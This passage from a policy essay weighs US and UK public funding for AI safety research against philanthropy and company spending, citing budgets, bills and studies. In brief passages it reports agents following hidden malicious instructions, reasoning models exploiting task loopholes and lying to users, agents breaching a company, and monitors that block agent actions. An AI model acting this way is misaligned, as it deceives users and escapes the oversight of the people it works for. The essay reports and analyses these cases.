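The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, including "up to" $10 million for US CAISI. NIST could therefore have given the center less than $10 million and still followed the instruction. UK AISI's 2025/26 budget of £66 million was more than six times that maximum, even before converting pounds to dollars.

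Not all of the $55 million counts as safety research, because measurement science includes plenty of general work on how well AI performs. Even the full amount would equal about 1.7% of the $3.3 billion that CSIS counts for non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025.

The Senate Appropriations Committee advertised $1.847 billion for NIST in fiscal 2026, including $1.25 billion to advance research. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $663 million of the total was for projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them outside NIST. These projects account for 96% of the agency's increase over 2025, while funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $857 million to $844 million.

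In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and US CAISI, without naming an amount. The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million (slightly above Congress's ceiling for 2026) to $28.0 million. It would also cut NIST's overall budget by 28%, not counting projects chosen by members of Congress. According to Gates and Szakal, CAISI would use the money to test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and to analyze advanced Chinese models.

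#### Permission to spend and money to spend

Congress usually passes two laws for a federal program. An authorization sets up the program and permits a level of spending. An appropriation provides the money, often less than the authorized amount. In 2022 Congress authorized about $15.6 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2024, but it later appropriated about $9.1 billion.

US CAISI received its 2026 funding without a law specifically authorizing the center. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would provide one and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The law would expire five years after enactment. If it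 were enacted in December 2026, the center would lose its legal basis about nine months before the last year of authorized funding ended.

The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" for the center's many duties, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase and promised to work on the amount later. An earlier draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

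| Measure | US CAISI, $ million a year | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to 10 | Provides money |
| Fiscal 2027 request | 28 | Asks Congress for money |
| House Science Committee bill | 20 | Would permit spending |
| Withdrawn amendment | 100 | None |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | 100 | Would permit spending, if introduced and passed |

Even at $100 million, little of the money might reach alignment researchers. The bill directs the center mostly to evaluate models, improve their security and compare American systems with foreign ones. It lists interpretability and robustness as subjects for voluntary standards and does not set up a grant program. The center could hire at most 15 technical experts under special pay rules, which cap salaries at the vice president's, well below what AI companies pay their best researchers. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that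 would have removed the limit of 15.

The center's director could also choose whether to publish evaluations. In a statement carried by Targeted News Service on 1 July 2026, Senator Ted Budd called on US CAISI to resume publishing its research on frontier models. Outside scientists can't learn from unpublished tests, though the tests may still help officials.

An appropriation does not guarantee spending either. Kovac reported that at a hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Kratsios said he was not aware of the details.

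#### Fiscal 2027

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a final budget for science. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its bill 32 to 28 in May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, slightly less than the administration requested. Senate appropriators released their draft on 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate amount for US CAISI.

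A stopgap law that ends on 11 December has kept the government open in the meantime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Such laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's level and stop them from starting new programs, so the center can't count on its requested increase while one is in force. On 7 December, *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026) reported that negotiators had finished the weekend without a deal, although one congressman expected the text of the bills that day.

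The authorization bill has its own deadline and will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. US CAISI could therefore get more money without a permanent legal basis, or the reverse.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

President Trump's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a short section on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan says developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to trust models in defense and other areas where lives are at stake. "Control" here means keeping an AI system within limits even if it tries to do harm, which is close to the first question in Britain's Alignment Project.

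The plan recommends a technology program led by DARPA, with help from US CAISI and the NSF, to advance all three. It also recommends prioritizing these subjects in the next national research strategy and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. The DARPA program is the closest the administration has come to what the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. But the plan sets no budget for it, and agencies still need appropriations.

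The clearest increase connected with the Action Plan is the additional $17 million requested for US CAISI, which Gates and Szakal explicitly link to the plan. Congress had not approved the request by 7 December 2026, and most of the money would go to testing and security. DARPA also funds relevant research, including AI Quantified, a program to find mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and can't do, but that program began in 2024, before the Action Plan.

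US CAISI has done some of the testing. In September 2025, as part of the plan's work on foreign AI, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This finding can help a company choose a model, but it doesn't show developers how to make an agent ignore such instructions.

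### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource, the shared facility in the senators' 2024 roadmap, has operated as a pilot since that year. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reported $30 million in new appropriations for it in the fiscal 2026 bill. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for Obernolte's CREATE AI Act, which would make the resource permanent.

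Roll Call reported that Obernolte described the resource as a way for researchers and students to "develop safe and trustworthy AI." His 2025 bill lists this among its purposes but reserves none of the computing or money for it. The Future of Life Institute's 25% rule would reserve $7.5 million of the $30 million.

The people who run the resource can still favor safety. The pilot's first call for proposals, in January 2024, invited work on testing AI systems, interpreting models, and making them resist attacks and obey safety guarantees. Later calls can cover other subjects, and the 2025 bill would set no minimum share for safety work.

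## Whether the argument for public money holds

The argument for public money rests on four claims, though its supporters rarely set them out together:

1. The world spends too little on technical safety research.
2. Companies and philanthropists will not close the gap.
3. Governments can buy useful research in time for it to matter.
4. The research lowers the risk.

The argument depends on all of these claims. Public funding is unnecessary if foundations would pay for the same projects anyway, and if the research doesn't work, it makes no difference who pays. The claim about private money has weakened most since 2023.

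### Too little money goes to safety

The 1–3% figure that supporters often quote from the *Science* paper is safety's share of AI publications, not of spending. A safety paper may cost a few thousand dollars and a large training run hundreds of millions, so safety's share of spending could be much smaller.

Estimates of safety and capabilities spending are rough. According to *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, the world spends $700 million to $1.25 billion a year on safety and more than $100 billion on capabilities, though both figures depend heavily on definitions. Chinese spending is a large gap in any global total. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 the previous June, but found no corresponding funding figures.

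The choice of comparison matters even more. Best Practice AI's *How much is being invested globally in AI* puts Big Tech's spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at about $660 billion. Much of that pays for answering customers' requests. The title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also indicates that most of the world's AI computing happens outside the leading labs.

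Safety's share is much higher in one company's own research budget. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company added that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so safety's share of staff or money may be above 6%. But the estimate covers only one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety.

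| Safety spending | Compared with | Safety as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| $0.7–1.25 billion a year worldwide | $100 billion a year of capabilities investment | 0.7–1.3% |
| $0.7–1.25 billion a year worldwide | $660 billion of Big Tech infrastructure spending, 2026 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Anthropic's computing for safety, one week of July 2026 | All Anthropic's computing for AI research | 6% |
| $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, fiscal 2026 | $3.3 billion of US non-defense AI research, fiscal 2025 | 1.7% |
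| £86 million for the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI | The same £86 million plus UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI | 5% |

A campaigner can quote 0.1% and a company 6%, and both can be right, but neither number shows that spending is too low. Car makers spend far more on engines than on seat belts, but we can't tell from that ratio alone whether they neglect seat belts.

A better argument starts from the size of the risk. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, made it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average annual income. If AI poses a risk anywhere near that size, and if spending reduces it even modestly, the right budget is many times the current one. This conclusion depends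 heavily on whether spending would reduce the risk.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate mitigation in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. The foundation, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has since greatly increased its own AI spending, so that ratio is probably out of date.

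Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, thinks the shortage is in policy work rather than technical research. He argues that technical research already gets considerably more money, and that it reduces risk only if companies and governments adopt the results. According to the review's summary, work on getting ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research.

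That is a good reason for a private donor to pay for advocacy. It is less useful to a government, which can't sensibly pay people to lobby it, and US law generally bars grantees from spending federal money on lobbying Congress. Governments can also require companies to adopt a method once it exists. But Dickens is right that a published method doesn't protect anyone unless it is used, and most of the funding proposals include little about adoption.

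### Private money will not close the gap

A published method for detecting deception in AI models is what economists call a public good. One company's use of it doesn't stop others from using it, and nobody can keep competitors from doing so. A company that pays for such research gets only part of the benefit, so it will pass up some projects whose benefit to society exceeds their cost.

Harm to outsiders is a separate problem. Suppose a company spends *x* on safety, the chance of a disaster is *p*(*x*), and the disaster would cost the world *L*. Society gains from more spending until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss, or −*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1. A company that would bear only a fraction *s* of the loss stops earlier, at −*p*′(*x*)*sL* = 1. If each $100 million spent halves the chance of disaster and the company would bear one-eighth of the loss, it spends $300 million too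 little, which is three halvings. Bankruptcy law keeps *s* small for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

Competition makes this worse. Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported.

Companies still pay for a lot of safety work, since customers avoid agents that delete their files. One AI company moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told the magazine that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Companies have a stronger reason to fix failures that customers notice every week than a failure that may happen once and mostly hurt other people.

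Some critics would change AI companies' incentives instead of spending public money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts hold developers liable even without proof of negligence. No court can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one.

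This moves *s* toward 1 in the formula. It gives a company a reason to make its own models safe but not to share the method with competitors, so the public-good problem remains. A levy on developers could pay for shared research. One percent of $660 billion is $6.6 billion, more than five times the wiki's highest estimate of current safety spending. But a public body would still have to choose the projects, so a levy would not remove the other difficulties of public grants.

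#### Philanthropy in 2026

Philanthropy is a bigger challenge to the case for public money. In July 2026, Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research, announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The base grant alone is about three times as large as the Alignment Project, a British-led fund of £27 million for 60 projects (about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to it).

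Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI grants in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a recruitment post for its AI teams. That total includes policy as well as technical work. The post described money sitting in accounts for another year because too few people could investigate grants, and said a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours also expects that much of the new money could take years to distribute, though Coefficient is its main funder.

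The blogger Scott Alexander doubted this account, telling lukeprog that he could name five organizations that could each use another $10 million well. The answer was that such groups may want other donors, fall below Coefficient's funding bar, or be waiting for staff to look at them. All three explanations are plausible, and they mean that good projects can lack money while a foundation has plenty.

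Philanthropy may provide much more. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic had listed by late November. But as Stan pointed out, relying on this money makes outside scrutiny of AI companies depend on those companies' share prices. For example, Coefficient supports Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face.

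In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading labs were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that older funders are also heavily exposed to AI.

#### What public grants still add

How much research a public grant adds now depends on what philanthropists do with the money it saves them. Suppose a government funds a $1 million project that Coefficient would otherwise have funded. If Coefficient then funds the next project on its list, the public money has added that project. If Coefficient has nobody free to investigate another project, its $1 million goes unspent and the public grant has added almost nothing.

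A government can also add more than it spends. Coefficient Giving says many of its best grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from another funder can allow Coefficient's main donor to give roughly one more dollar. If people are scarcer than money, the experts a public body employs to select projects also help. UK AISI's scientists spent weeks with shortlisted applicants, and Coefficient says it lacks time for that kind of work.

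Public money probably adds most where charitable foundations are weak: at universities that depend on government grants, in research that needs classified information, and in long projects that must continue even if AI share prices fall. It adds least when it funds well-known safety groups that several foundations already want to support.

### Public money buys useful research in time

More money helps only if there are researchers to fund. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on lukeprog's post, extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety. A grantmaker at Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) thought this was probably too low, but even 1,400 is 14 times the Future of Life Institute's rough figure for 2023. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy before the name change, wrote that staff had been "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent, ready-to-fund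 technical projects they found. Because it came from a funder, this is probably the hardest objection for advocates of rapid budget increases to answer.

Resolution's answer is to pay well above university and non-profit levels, though the pay won't match the value of shares in a leading lab. Governments find this harder, as the salary limits at US CAISI show. They can train people instead, but a doctorate that starts in 2027 will finish around 2032.

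Computing is expensive as well. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. At that price, the average Alignment Project award of about $600,000 would buy 19 chips and leave nothing for salaries. Epoch AI estimates that the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s. Renting chips for a few weeks makes a grant go much further, and a lot of good safety research needs only small models, but research on how the largest models behave can't rely on small ones.

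Companies can solve the problem by giving researchers access on terms the companies choose. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's training service for work on models whose weights are public. Interpretability researchers can study the internal activity of such models. Ordinary paid access to a closed model gives them mainly its outputs, and a government grant doesn't change that unless the government also negotiates or requires deeper access.

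#### Grant schedules and the pace of AI

The Alignment Project took about six and a half months from its launch to its first awards. The cyber tasks that UK AISI tracks were doubling in length every five months, so they became about two and a half times as long in that time. By the end of a one-year project, they would be roughly 13 times as long as they were at the launch.

Work inside the companies changed even faster. Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised, and another copy of Claude judged which work met that definition. The Alignment Project announced its awards in February, so a project planned around human researchers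 writing all their own code was out of date before it was half finished.

Dickens warns in a review that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. This is a serious objection to slow grants, but some findings last. For example, a proof about what training can guarantee will still hold after the model its author had in mind is obsolete. Other findings, such as a list of phrases that defeat one chatbot's safeguards, may be out of date by the next release.

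Public funders can also move faster than they usually do. Coefficient took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirming the grant. In 2020 the NSF used an existing scheme for urgent research to fund work on Covid-19 without outside peer review. Hurried reviewers will fund more bad projects, but that may be acceptable for small grants.

AI can shorten the research itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The computing cost about $18,000, less than the Alignment Project's smallest award. If this works on other problems, a modest public grant could buy far more research than it did in 2025.

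The agents had a score to improve, but the hardest alignment problems lack a trustworthy one. Resolution is betting on mathematical theory partly because it offers more ways to check whether a result is true. Public money could usefully pay people to do that checking.

No grant design removes the risk that a government will reverse its policy. The American institute changed its name and purpose less than two years after its launch, and Britain has not run a second Alignment Project round in 2026. A foundation can also change its priorities, but its leadership doesn't change with elections.

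### The research lowers the risk

The best evidence comes from methods that companies or governments now use. Coefficient Giving funded Redwood Research's early work on safeguards that still function when a model tries to defeat them, and UK AISI now works on the same problem. Anthropic runs a monitor that checks its agents' actions before they take effect. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000 actions. Some were surely harmless, and the count excludes dangerous actions that the monitor missed, but the blocking very likely prevented some harm.

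Larger claims rely on models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a lab that moves computing from customers to safety research early on. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic case and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. Both reductions roughly halve the cumulative hazard, *H* = −ln(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of catastrophe. But the model assumes that safety computing produces knowledge that lowers later hazard, which is the point in dispute. It also describes a choice inside a lab and doesn't estimate the effect of government grants.

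#### Safety work that improves capabilities

Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues raised a different doubt in *Safetywashing* (2024). They suspected that many "safety" tests mostly measured general capability. They collected many language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to one number for general capability. Then they calculated the correlation between each safety test's ranking of the models and the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

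Scores on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. The Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy but also rewards correct answers, had a correlation above 0.9, while a purer measure of calibration error had one of around 0.2. On a test that penalizes models for knowledge useful for building weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe.

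A funder who rewards progress on TruthfulQA may be paying for something companies will do anyway. These correlations between models don't show what any particular research project causes, but they help identify where public money is most useful, namely on problems that greater capability alone doesn't solve. The NSF's 2023 program had already applied a version of this rule.

Later evidence suggests that such problems exist. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained to reason tend to exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Greater ability has not removed these faults. Thinking Machines is now asking researchers whether training can improve a model's defensive cyber skills more than its offensive ones, which would at least tilt progress toward safety. The overlap between safety and capabilities work also affects timing. In Gan's simulations,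 committing computing to safety before anyone knows which methods work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

#### Whose problems the money addresses

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023. They argued that fear of hypothetical powerful AI distracted from exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. The same objection applies to funding, because a grant for research on deceptive models does not help someone denied a loan by a faulty algorithm.

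The one-third proposal addresses this partly by counting work on bias as safety. The agent incidents of summer 2026 also make the danger less hypothetical. But a government with a fixed budget still has to choose how to divide money between these problems. It should say how much it spends on each, because a single "AI safety" total doesn't show the split.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's and argued that funders can shape which questions researchers ask without dictating any answers. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI presents its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project as support for ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading labs. Having a public body select the projects is a reasonable safeguard, but it would be stronger if researchers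 did not also depend on the same companies for computing and access.

Independent researchers can follow fashions as well. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun complained that jobs and funding discourage ambitious safety research. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris replied that work on reverse-engineering models had probably been bad for the field overall, because the talented people who did it could have worked on something else. The US AI Action Plan prioritizes interpretability, which includes this work, so if Shlegeris is right, the federal government may be about to fund the wrong research.

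#### Research without a halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think alignment research can't catch up while AI development continues. They argue that the field is too immature, and the problem too hard, for anyone to solve it before the first superintelligent systems are built. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Many models near the frontier have already passed the upper limit. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

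If they are right, doubling the grants while the race goes on may mostly provide reassurance. But the halt they propose would last until researchers had solved the critical alignment problems, so it would need the research too. It would also need reliable ways to check how other countries are using their chips, which is another technical problem that governments have an obvious reason to fund work on. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Until it does, a government can pay for research that would be useful with or without a halt, provided ministers don't treat the grants as a substitute for deciding whether development should slow down.
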